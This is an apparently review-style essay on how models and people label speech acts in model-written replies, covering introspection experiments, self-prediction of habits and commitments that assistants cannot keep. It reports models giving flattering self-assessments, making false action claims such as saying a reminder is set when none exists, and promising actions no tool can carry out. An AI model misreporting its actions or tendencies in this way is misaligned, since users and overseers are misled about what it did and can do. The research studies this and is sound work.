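Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, reduced this problem by letting readers decide which answers counted as correct. They used GPT-4o to write settings that would give an ordinary question a particular force, such as scolding or offering, and kept only the items on which at least four of five readers chose the same meaning. On 400 hard items, people averaged 88%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%, all from 2025. The gap between people and models is probably larger than it would be in ordinary conversation, because Arai and Ren picked these items partly for disagreement between people and models, and because keeping only the items on which readers agreed raises the human score.

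When models make mistakes, they often read too much into a question. In one scene, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the reading "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

*DRInQ* also includes something close to a model labelling a speech act before writing it. GPT-4o received a speech act, wrote a setting to bring it out, and stated what the speaker would then mean. In a normal sample of the items, readers chose GPT-4o's stated meaning 81% of the time. They did so most often for rhetorical comments and insults, at nearly 90%, and less often for requests and offers. This is quite different from a model labelling its own advice, because GPT-4o was writing about fictional speakers and had not chosen the act itself. But it suggests that when a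 model tries to perform a given act indirectly, readers will fairly often take it for a different act.

### Text that models wrote

Chatbot replies tend to be longer than conversational turns and contain more hedged suggestions, so results from human dialogue may not carry over to them. Refusals are one of the easy cases to classify. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two annotators independently coded 100 replies to potentially harmful requests and agreed perfectly on whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all. Within the 77 refusals, κ was 0.92 for whether the model offered an alternative and 1.00 for whether it made a suggestion about proper conduct. For these last two labels, however, the annotators only had to judge whether something like a suggestion was present, not how forceful it was.

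Agreement was much lower when annotators had to judge what a model did with a disputed claim. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined models' replies to users who disagreed with them. Two experts who labeled the outcome of the claim reached a κ of only 0.54 with each other, and a judge model reached 0.52 with one of them. The judge model was about as reliable as a second expert, but neither was very reliable.

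The largest set of speech act labels for model-written text comes from *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), in which copies of Llama 3.2, a 2024 model, played 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us*. Most players in this game do chores on a map while one or more impostors try to kill them without being caught, and everyone meets from time to time to vote somebody out. Google's Gemini sorted 34,882 utterances from these meetings into Searle's classes and labelled 98% of them directives. On a sample of 50 utterances, two human coders agreed with each other 72% of the time, and Gemini agreed with the humans at the same rate.

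Milkowski and Weninger took this as a reason to trust Gemini, but across three runs on the full set, it gave only 40.9% of utterances the same label every time. This is hard to reconcile with the 98%, because if each run had labelled 98% of the utterances directives, all three would have matched on at least 94%. The 98% may come from a majority vote, in which case about a fifth of the labels in an average run went against the majority. The human sample raises a similar doubt, since two coders who disagreed on 14 of 50 utterances can't both have called nearly all of them directives.

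The 72% agreement between coders is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Milkowski and Weninger do not correct it for chance. If each coder had labelled 80% of the sample as directives, they would have agreed on at least 64% by chance alone, and κ would have been no higher than 0.22. The finding that these agents speak almost entirely in directives is therefore weakly supported. Anyone who asks a model to label its own output should ask more than once, since a label that changes between runs can't be reliable.

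In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines*, Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues (2025) asked people with little experience of ChatGPT to have it teach them about the dangers of social media. Pairs of annotators labelled the speech acts on both sides of 12 conversations. Their overall agreement (κ) was 0.92, with 0.95 for thanking and 0.91 for factual statements, but it was just below zero for general opinions, negative answers and yes–no questions. These low values don't necessarily mean that people cannot recognise an opinion, because κ can fall below zero when a label is very rare and each annotator uses it once or twice, on different sentences. They do show that a high overall κ may come almost entirely from agreement on the common labels.

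The annotators had more trouble with a second set of labels, which marked commands. They disagreed about whether the chatbot's suggestions were commands, especially when the user did nothing visible in response. Koyuturk and colleagues then had a February 2025 version of GPT-4o do the labelling. Its accuracy averaged 73% across everything it labelled, and its error rate was highest for speech acts.

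### Human disagreement as a ceiling

Most of the scores above are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably do better. Disagreement among human readers will still limit their scores, because a model can hardly agree with two people much more than they agree with each other. For some kinds of indirect speech, readers agree very little.

The *CEI* benchmark shows how little people can agree when they interpret indirect remarks, which limits how well a model can match their labels. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 scenes with sarcastic, evasive, passive-aggressive or otherwise indirect remarks. Three trained students labelled each scene with one of eight emotions that the speaker might be feeling. This is not speech act labelling, but it also requires readers to work out what lies behind the words. Agreement was 0.21 on Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two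 labellers, and ranged from 0.25 for sarcasm down to 0.06 for remarks that change the subject. All three students agreed on only 14% of the scenes and chose three different emotions on 31%. In one scene, a sibling who always ends up cooking says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again." One student chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy.

The seven models did worse than the students. The best model in the main test, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, scored 25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The students matched the final labels 61% of the time on average, but they had an advantage because their own votes helped decide those labels. Chun and colleagues also counted answers in an unreadable format as wrong, including more than a third of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. The real gap is therefore smaller than these figures suggest.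 Still, human uncertainty does not fully explain the models' errors, since the models did worst on sarcasm, where people agreed most.

Readers who disagree about the right label can still agree that some answers are wrong. The students chose three different emotions for 94 scenes, but for 38 of those they agreed on whether the feeling was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. Similarly, readers of a chatbot's reply could agree that it was steering the user towards a train but disagree about how firmly. An evaluator can allow for this by collecting labels from several readers and accepting any label that a fair share of them chose.

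### Right answers from a remembered rule

A labeller can also be right without having thought about the speaker. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something means presenting yourself as believing it. This is Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. It makes a good test because the problem lies in the speech act rather than its content.

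Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 200 such sentences to 12 models from 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and members of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Each model had to say whether each sentence made sense when a speaker sincerely said it. The models ranked the sentences as people do, below ordinary ones and above outright contradictions, except for Haiku with its reasoning mode on. Rewording the sentences made little difference.

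In one version that changed the speech act, a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Reading a line aloud doesn't commit anyone to believing it, so the sentence is no longer odd. The models accepted it more often, by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. For ordinary sentences, the classroom setting raised acceptance by 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models were evidently responding to whether Robin was asserting something or only reading it out.

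Zheng and colleagues then tested how the models reached these judgements. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener works out what situation a speaker is in by asking when such a speaker would say those words:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Here L(s | u) is the probability a listener assigns to situation s after hearing utterance u, P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand, and S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in that situation is to say u. The researchers described 12 situations. For each one, every model rated how likely Robin was to say a sentence and, in a separate question, how likely the situation was once Robin had said it. A model that reasons as the framework describes should consider only the situations in which it thinks Robin would say the sentence.

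Most models failed this test. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't help believing that it isn't. Most models rated it implausible that Robin would then say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when given the sentence, they accepted the same situation as an explanation of it. With reasoning on, the models accepted 27% to 58% of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family. Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences and apply it.

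This conclusion needs some caution because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, as the researchers acknowledge. They also compared the ratings with a theory, not with ratings from people, who might be inconsistent too. But the distinction matters for self-labels, where the model is the speaker. A remembered rule is enough to recognise "I promise I'll remind you" as a promise, but it is less dependable when the label depends on the model's own position, such as what it has evidence for or has the authority to demand.

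### Recommending or instructing

People and models reading text they did not write are good at judging whether a reply complies or refuses, whether an utterance asks for something, and whether it states a plain fact. In the Pinter play, o1 found 242 of the 253 requests, many of which were easier to identify because they were questions. However, it labelled the imperative "Tell me" as telling rather than requesting.

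Fact and opinion are harder to separate. Of o1's 139 errors in the play, 39 were opinions that it labelled as statements of fact, and Todorović and colleagues admit that the line between the two is largely subjective. o1 also missed 18 expressions of intention, which the scheme defines as speakers stating what they will or won't do, and labelled 12 of them as statements of fact. A model could make the same mistake with "I'll remind you at ten" and say that it was informing the user of a future event.

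Recommending and instructing are probably the hardest pair to separate in the train reply. In the play, o1 labelled all five of the suggestions it missed as requests. The researchers define requests as benefiting the speaker and suggestions as benefiting the hearer. That criterion doesn't help with "Book the seat now", which benefits the user whether it is a recommendation or an instruction.

In the learner–chatbot study, trained people disagreed about nearly the same distinction in a chatbot's own words. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found a similar difficulty with messages from people's work with AI models on images, acronyms and outreach letters. Three annotators labelled each message as collaborative or directive and reached only moderate agreement. Agreement between an automatic classifier and their consensus was κ = 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the task.

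These studies measure distinctions close to the one between recommending and instructing. The large ones that use Searle's classes don't help, because they put both in the same class. If the results for similar distinctions are a fair guide, an outsider labelling a chatbot's reply as "recommending" or "instructing" might reach a κ between 0.2 and 0.5. Agreement would be this low partly because the difference depends on the speaker's authority, which the words often don't reveal. A labeller needs to see the operator's instructions to the model, and even those may not state how much authority the model has. So when a model labels its reply a recommendation and a human reader labels it an instruction, the disagreement alone is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

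## Whether a model knows more about its output than a reader does

A reader who labels a chatbot's reply has only the words and their setting. The model also carried out the computation that produced the reply, and some of that computation might bear on the reply's purpose. For example, a rail company might train a model to fill its emptier trains. A reader could not detect this aim from a neutral paragraph about departures. If the model could report it, the model's account of its reply would be more informative than the reader's.

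A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same text lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can feel without watching themselves but others have to infer from their faces, their words or a measurement. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) say that a model introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same or less computation. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The sleeper correctly reports a fever, but this isn't introspection because anyone could have read the thermometer.

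To apply this standard, researchers can give the same prompt and reply to the model that wrote the reply and to another model, ask both the same question, and see whether the author is right more often. For many speech act labels it probably won't be, since any competent reader can supply them. Inside information matters more for questions that the text leaves open, such as "Did you mean that as a recommendation?" or "Would you have named another train if your operator hadn't asked you to promote this one?"

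### A word placed in the model's mouth

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports the experiment closest to asking a model "Did you mean that?" It uses a method called concept injection. A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text it processes. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations on the same request about other words. Adding this pattern to the activations during a different conversation pushes the model towards the concept of bread without changing the text, so the model can't learn of the change by reading.

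Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject "thoughts", then asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. A response counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model that has already written "bread" could work out the answer from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never claimed to detect one.

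In the second experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually said it was an accident. But when Lindsey injected the bread pattern into the activations for the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 called "bread" an accident less often and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

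In one control, injecting the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone can't explain the result. In another, injecting the bread pattern later, while the model was reading the question about its intention, did not have the effect either. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its state before the word appeared. If the model had only reread the conversation and judged "bread" an unlikely reply, changing that earlier state should have made no difference.

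This is evidence that a model's answer to "Did you mean that?" can draw on something a reader lacks, but also that the answer can be wrong. After Lindsey planted a suitable state, the model claimed to have chosen "bread" when it had not. The result may not extend from words to speech acts, because "bread" is an odd response to an unrelated sentence, whereas "I'd take the 22:40" fits the conversation equally well as advice or as a remark about the speaker's own tastes. To test speech acts similarly, a researcher could look for an activation pattern for recommending, add it before an ambiguous reply, and see whether the model then calls the reply a recommendation.

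Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and still usually fail. They also seem to rely on several narrow mechanisms. Injection about halfway through the network's layers had the most effect on whether Opus 4.1 disowned a word, while injection about two-thirds of the way through had the most effect on whether it detected a "thought". Success at one kind of self-report is therefore weak evidence of success at another.

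G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models predict the next word with much more certainty when they wrote the preceding text than when another model did, so in some sense they register the difference. But when someone asks a model whether its reply contains inserted text, a separate mechanism, which operates only when needed, produces the answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9–35% of inserted passages that opposed its preferences, with no false alarms, relying partly on mismatches in style.

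### Simpler explanations

Critics have looked for ways a model could report correctly without inside information. Song and colleagues studied temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. An earlier study had asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether their temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues gave a similar task to four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, with elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) as the subject. They asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

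They then had each of four models judge the temperature behind its own sentences and behind sentences by the other three. The models did no better on their own sentences than on the others, and no better than chance on either. This is a demanding test, because software applies the temperature when it picks a word from the network's output, so the network may never represent the setting. A model's reason for recommending a train might be easier to report. Still, the experiment shows how a self-report can sound informed when it is based on the style of the text. Similarly, a model might say that it was "only informing" because its reply sounds neutral.

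*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the concept-injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Both models were much better at detecting an injection than at naming the concept. At the best layers for each task, Qwen detected 54% of injections and correctly named 14%, and Llama detected 32% and named 13%. Neither model raised a false alarm in a few dozen control trials. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, but they weren't.

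Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They also tested making the models say the concept word earlier in the conversation. This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection, so the two abilities are at least partly separate. The detections should be discounted somewhat, because at many layers the models were just as likely to say yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection. Even at one of the better layers, an injected Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It still detected its own injections more often than it made these false claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think part of the effect is real.

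If self-labels work this way, a model might detect that a reply is out of character without being able to tell whether the reply is a recommendation, an instruction or a promise. The model would then name the act by rereading the reply, as any reader could.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question the evidence in two ways. They first examine a method in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Models do this well, which seems to show that they can read their own activations. But simple classifiers trained only on the input words, before the network had processed them in context, did at least as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues redefined the groups so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy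 fell almost to the level they would reach by always choosing the more common label.

Their second target is concept injection. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which could tell real injections from ordinary trials, often reported an injection in this condition too. Even when they could answer that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't tell the prompt manipulation from a real injection. Llama mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly chose no intervention. A chatbot might similarly attribute a pushy recommendation to its training when the cause was a line in the operator's prompt.

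Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. Their standard for introspection is also stricter than a model needs to meet to label its own speech acts. They require the model to represent its own state as a state, and don't count a report as introspection just because it depends on that state. A mechanism that triggers whenever activations get too large would detect injections without introspecting in this sense. But a user who asks whether a reply was meant as advice needs an answer that depends on the right facts, and a mechanism of that kind could be good enough.

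Later work supports both sides. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked an OLMo 3 model which sentence it was. The fully pretrained model was right 90% of the time. But a simple classifier given the model's activations was right 98% of the time at an early stage of training, when the model was still guessing, and it beat chance even on an untrained network. The disturbance is so easy to detect that detecting it is weak evidence of wider self-knowledge. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers a more favourable interpretation of similar evidence. It identifies components inside a model that affect whether the model reports a disturbance and where it locates it, which suggests that the model processes information about its state before answering. Both accounts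 may be right, since a model can use information about its internal state in its reports even if that information is so far crude.

### Training a model to report on itself

Ordinary training does little to reward a model for describing its internal states correctly, so the failures above may reflect a lack of practice. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) trained models on questions about their own processing that have exact answers. Some modern models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to a few of them. Geiping asked which expert a given layer had ranked highest for a particular word. The text doesn't contain the answer, and in a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

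After training, the models could answer many such questions, including ones about which words they had considered likely at a given point. The ability carried over to longer conversations and to other placements of the question. The models could not learn to report what share of the work went to the leading expert, and they had to guess when two experts were so nearly tied that rounding errors decided between them. When Geiping changed which experts the model used, its reports usually stayed above chance, so they depended at least partly on the real routing.

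Training can also teach a shortcut. Rubin and colleagues report in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) that a model can describe an internal signal accurately by using other information that happens to accompany it. Training on cases in which researchers had altered the signal itself reduced the problem. For speech acts, the most obvious shortcut is the user's request. A model that says "I was recommending" whenever someone has asked for advice will usually be right, but wrong when it answered with bare facts.

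The strongest evidence for a useful form of privileged access comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The researchers gave the open model Qwen3.6-27B an observer role alongside the user and the assistant. The observer runs on the same network as the assistant and answers questions about it. They trained it on questions with checkable answers, such as what the assistant would do next or which hidden instruction lay behind a reply, then tested it on behaviour that had not appeared in training. In one test, the observer had to say whether the assistant had changed a moral verdict to agree with the user. A reader who sees only the final verdict can't easily tell, because the answer depends on what the assistant would have said without pressure from the user.

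The researchers measured each method by AUROC, the probability that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the behaviour than to a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect method has 1.

| Who judges the assistant's behaviour | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant, asked a follow-up question | 0.776 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
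| The assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| The trained observer | 0.907 |
| Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

Before training, asking the assistant was worse than asking an outsider, and afterwards the shared network gave the observer an advantage. The last row probably overstates that advantage. The two trained outside models scored below a third that had no special training, so their training may not have suited them. The gap of 0.08 between the observer and the untrained outside model is a more cautious estimate. When both could reason before stating a probability, they tied at 0.82, although this format generally lowered scores. The study also covers only one assistant and yes-or-no questions. These results fit the conclusion of the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that privileged access is possible for certain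 tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

The questions in that study resemble the one about the railway's emptier trains, since both concern what shaped a reply that looks ordinary. An observer trained in this way might be able to say that the paragraph about departures was steering the user.

### Claims about habits

A model can also describe what it generally does, for example by saying "I inform, I do not advise". Such a claim is a prediction about many replies, most of them not yet written. In 2024 Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model on records of that behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which they took as evidence of privileged access. Lindsey recounts that other researchers objected that models are better at predicting models that resemble them,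 and that every model resembles itself most. Singh and colleagues add that a model could predict its behaviour by running through its response in advance, without representing anything about itself.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a broader test of whether models can describe their habits. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pressure, lying, cheating on tasks and breaking company policy. They tested six small and mid-sized models, plus three frontier models both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries. Each evaluation covered many situations. One evaluation, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each school or university subject. The researchers then compared the measured rates with predictions using the correlation r, which is 1 if the predictions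 rise and fall exactly in line with behaviour and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

| Basis of the prediction | Mean r |
|---|---|
| The model is asked about itself, given only a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model is asked about itself and sees its record in other situations | +0.19 |
| The model is asked about itself and sees the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model is asked about capable AI agents in general and sees the same questions | +0.28 |
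| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The models could barely predict their own behaviour when given only a description. Seeing the exact questions helped, but they did about as well when asked about AI agents in general (the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error). Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still. A separate model also made better predictions than the model itself when both read the same record of that model's behaviour (+0.28 against +0.19). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe how AI assistants tend to behave and have little special knowledge of their own tendencies.

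Self-reports did not pick up how individual models differed, even in the evaluations of company policy, where most of the reliable variation was specific to each model. Similarity between the models therefore can't explain the failure there. It could explain it in the evaluation of how accurately the models answered questions in different subjects, where there were almost no individual differences to report. On the four evaluations where a comparison was possible, the frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

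The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was to make their answers more flattering. On six evaluations in which a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models put their own rate 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the rate for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact questions, the gap was 0.09. They rated themselves higher than other agents on answering questions correctly, so they weren't just giving low numbers out of habit. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

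None of the nine evaluations covered how often a model advises or informs. But "I inform, I do not advise" has the same form as the claims that failed, and if a model was trained to treat advising as risky, the flattering shift would lead it to understate how often it advises. An operator who wants to know how often a model advises would do better to label a few hundred of its replies than to ask it.

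Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour doesn't easily solve the problem. When Blandfort and Pawar tried this on four models, predictions improved for the behaviour in the training data but not for other behaviours. The training also changed the behaviour it covered, so the predictions partly described how each model behaved before training.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found better self-reports in a narrower case. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa, who is buying a washing machine. Each character gave random weights to five features, such as noise and price, and the models saw only examples of choices. The researchers asked the models for the weights in separate conversations. After 1,000 training steps, the largest model already chose well, but the weights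 it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.83, although the researchers had not trained the model to report weights.

The weights were random, so a model could not have guessed them from common sense or general knowledge of AI assistants. Atkinson and colleagues also found that, in models that reported accurately, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting, which suggests that the reports came from the same source as the choices. But a model can evidently act on a preference well before it can describe it, and two of the smaller models ended up giving reports that contradicted their choices.

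These results may differ from the poor results for general habits because the models had to report a different kind of thing. A fixed set of weights can be stored in the network, where the model can draw on it when it reports. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across many situations does not exist in the network until someone runs the model in all of them. How often a model gives advice is such a rate. A rule that the model applies in every conversation, such as "never name a particular train", might be easier for it to report.

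### Labels declared in advance

Putting the label before the reply may not avoid these problems. Readers can check whether the reply fits the label, but the two may match because the label influenced the reply. A language model chooses each word based on all the words before it, including its own. Once it has written "Here's some general information", plain facts become a more likely continuation than a recommendation.

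Suppose 100 users ask the same question about getting home, and without a label the model would recommend a train 60 times and only list departures 40 times. If the model starts each reply with a label and then follows it, all 100 labels can be right. Suppose instead that the model predicts the kind of reply in a separate conversation, and the copy that writes the reply doesn't have the prediction. If random word choice determines which kind of reply that copy writes, the best strategy is to predict a recommendation every time, which is right only 60 times. The extra 40 matches in the first case come from the model following its label.

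The match is still useful to someone who asked for information and got it. It shows that the model can control which act it performs, but not that it knows what it would have done otherwise. A researcher can separate the two by hiding the prediction from the writer. The designers of the Qwen observer did this by questioning it before the assistant replied and keeping its answers out of the assistant's view. A researcher can also put the wrong label at the start of a reply. If the model then performs the act the label names, the label is determining the act.

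A model may have something like a plan before it writes. G. and Lindsey gave chat models open-ended prompts and found that the models had largely settled on a topic before producing the first word. When the researchers inserted an opening on a different topic, the models became less certain about how to continue. A label written before the rest of the output could therefore report an existing plan. But these experiments concerned topics, and a model could settle on trains as its topic without settling whether to recommend one.

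Direct comparisons between the speech act a model declares and the one raters identify would help here. *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) comes close. A language model controlled a robot in group conversations and explained why the robot was joining in, and a researcher labelled the robot's utterances by hand as questions, answers, acknowledgements and so on. The study examined how the explanations and the utterances differed between two conversational roles, but it didn't score whether each explanation matched the act that the utterance performed.

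### A matching test for speech acts

A direct test would have several models write replies and then label their own and each other's. Every labeller should see the same material, including the operator's instructions, the conversation, the definitions of the labels and any reasoning the author wrote down. If only the author sees the operator's instructions, a better score shows that the instructions were useful but isn't evidence of privileged access. Several people who know the setting would provide the reference labels.

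Comparing an author with one outsider isn't enough, because the author may simply be the better labeller. With two models, A and B, each labelling both sets of replies, the advantage of being the author is:

advantage = ½ × [(A on A's replies − B on A's replies) + (B on B's replies − A on B's replies)]

Suppose model A labels 85% of its own replies correctly and 80% of model B's, while B labels 78% of its own correctly and 79% of A's. The model that wrote the replies leads by six points on A's replies and trails by two on B's, so the average advantage from being the author is two points. Most of A's six-point lead therefore came from skill at labelling, not self-knowledge. With accuracy around 80% and independent errors, it would take about 1,600 replies from each model for a two-point advantage to be twice its standard error.

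Even a positive result might only show that a model is good at reading text in its own style. To check for this, the researchers could train a second model on many labelled replies from the first, as Binder and colleagues did for behaviour. They could also show the first model its own reply in a new conversation, presented as someone else's, to remove any bias from authorship, such as favouring its own work.

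The test should include a second kind of question, because inside information can add little when the label is clear from the text. The researchers could also ask how the reply would have differed if one thing had changed. For example, they could ask whether the model would still have recommended the 22:40 without the operator's request to promote it, then check by removing the request and generating the reply many times. All the labellers could see the request, but only the author's network had computed how much weight to give it.

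## Promises and what the system can carry out

Any competent reader would take "I'll remind you at ten" as a promise, so a model that labels it a promise is right. But the reader can't tell from the reply whether a reminder will arrive. That depends on whether the model has a scheduling tool, whether it called the tool, and whether it will run again before the user's next message. A user who asks "Was that a promise?" probably wants to know whether she can rely on it, so a correct "yes" can mislead her.

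When a model promises to send a reminder, three faults are easy to confuse. The model mislabels the promise if it says it was only giving information. It makes a promise it can't keep if nothing in the system can send a reminder. It breaks the promise if it could have sent the reminder but didn't. An evaluator can identify mislabeling from readers' judgments of the words, but needs the system's configuration to show that the model couldn't keep the promise, and a record of later actions to show that the model broke it.

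### The parts of a commitment

The October 2026 study *Empty Commitments* represents a commitment as ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. A debtor x owes a creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless the release ρ cancels the debt. In the train reply, the model is the debtor, the user is the creditor, and the action is reminding her. The condition is met at ten o'clock. The window is short because a reminder at 22:39 would be too late for her to catch the 22:40. The release could be a message from the user that she has set her own alarm.

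The study mainly concerns promises that depend on a trigger other than the user's next message. A model can usually keep "Once you send the file, I'll review it", because it runs again when the user writes, but "I'll remind you at ten" requires the system to act unprompted.

A model's promise is an empty commitment if nothing in the system's tools or runtime can carry it out. It can fail in three ways, sometimes more than one at once. In a capability failure, no tool performs the action. In a temporal failure, the action is due when the model isn't running, and the model has no way to schedule it. In an agentive failure, the model promises that a person will act but has no way to pass the task to them.

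Even when the system could keep a promise, the promise is unanchored if the model never made the tool call to carry it out. The model may instead make a false action claim, reporting an action as done when no tool has done it.

| Reply | State of the system | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll email you the timetable" | No email tool | Capability failure |
| "I'll remind you at ten" | No scheduler | Temporal failure |
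| "A colleague will call you tonight" | No way to reach staff | Agentive failure |
| "I'll remind you at ten" | A scheduler that the model didn't call | Unanchored promise |
| "Done! Reminder set for ten" | No reminder exists | False action claim |

"Done! Reminder set for ten" has the form of an assertion, so "I was informing you" labels it correctly even though the information is false. A promise the system can't carry out fails the strict felicity condition that the speaker be able to do what is promised, but "I promised" is still the correct label by the competent reader's standard.

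### How often models promise what they can't do

The researchers assembled 293 requests that invite a promise. Users asked for a reminder, an alert when some event happened, a call from staff, a summary the next morning, or for the assistant to remember something next time. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, answered each request in five setups. The simplest setup had no tools, and another had basic ones such as a clock and a document search. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a ticket system that reaches human staff.

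With no tools and no information about their runtime, the four models made an empty commitment in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. The rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies in the same setup, and made no false action claims in 5,860 replies across all setups. It usually said it couldn't do what the user wanted or explained how they could arrange it themselves.

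The gap between 45.9% and 4.4% is large, but GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. The human annotators who checked the grading saw only replies from the open-weight models. GPT-6.1 Sol also ran with a small amount of reasoning, while the other models had reasoning switched off.

The rates also depend heavily on what the user asks for. Requests to remember something led to failure 82% of the time, and requests to watch for an event only 19% of the time. When the system prompt cast the models as customer support agents for a utility company, the overall failure rate fell to 30.6%. But promises that a colleague would act rose from 1.3% to 27.3% of the promises the models made on their own initiative. Support agents speak for an organisation, and the models evidently copy how they make promises for their colleagues.

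These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary conversation. The researchers looked for suitable requests in two large collections of chatbot logs but kept none, because people had mostly asked for text rather than later action. They wrote just over half of the requests from templates. The models failed on 52% of those, compared with 26% of the requests adapted from commands to voice assistants.

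Adding a scheduler reduced the open-weight models' failure rate to 14.8%, and some of the remaining failures were unanchored promises. Excluding replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder, 7.6% of the open-weight models' promises that needed a tool call lacked one, compared with 1.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. These rates may be too low because the researchers checked only that the model had called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would count as anchored.

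### Three remedies

The researchers tried to reduce the failures in three ways. The simplest was to add a few facts to the system prompt, such as "You cannot act between messages or after this conversation ends." The second, a "capability card", also instructed the model to either call the right tool now or say plainly that the request is impossible. In the third, an automatic checker reviewed each finished reply, and the model rewrote any reply the checker flagged.

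Any of these could make a model too cautious, so the researchers also measured over-refusal, the share of feasible requests that the model declined. The table gives the results for the four open-weight models together. With no tools, none of the requests was feasible, so over-refusal could not be measured.

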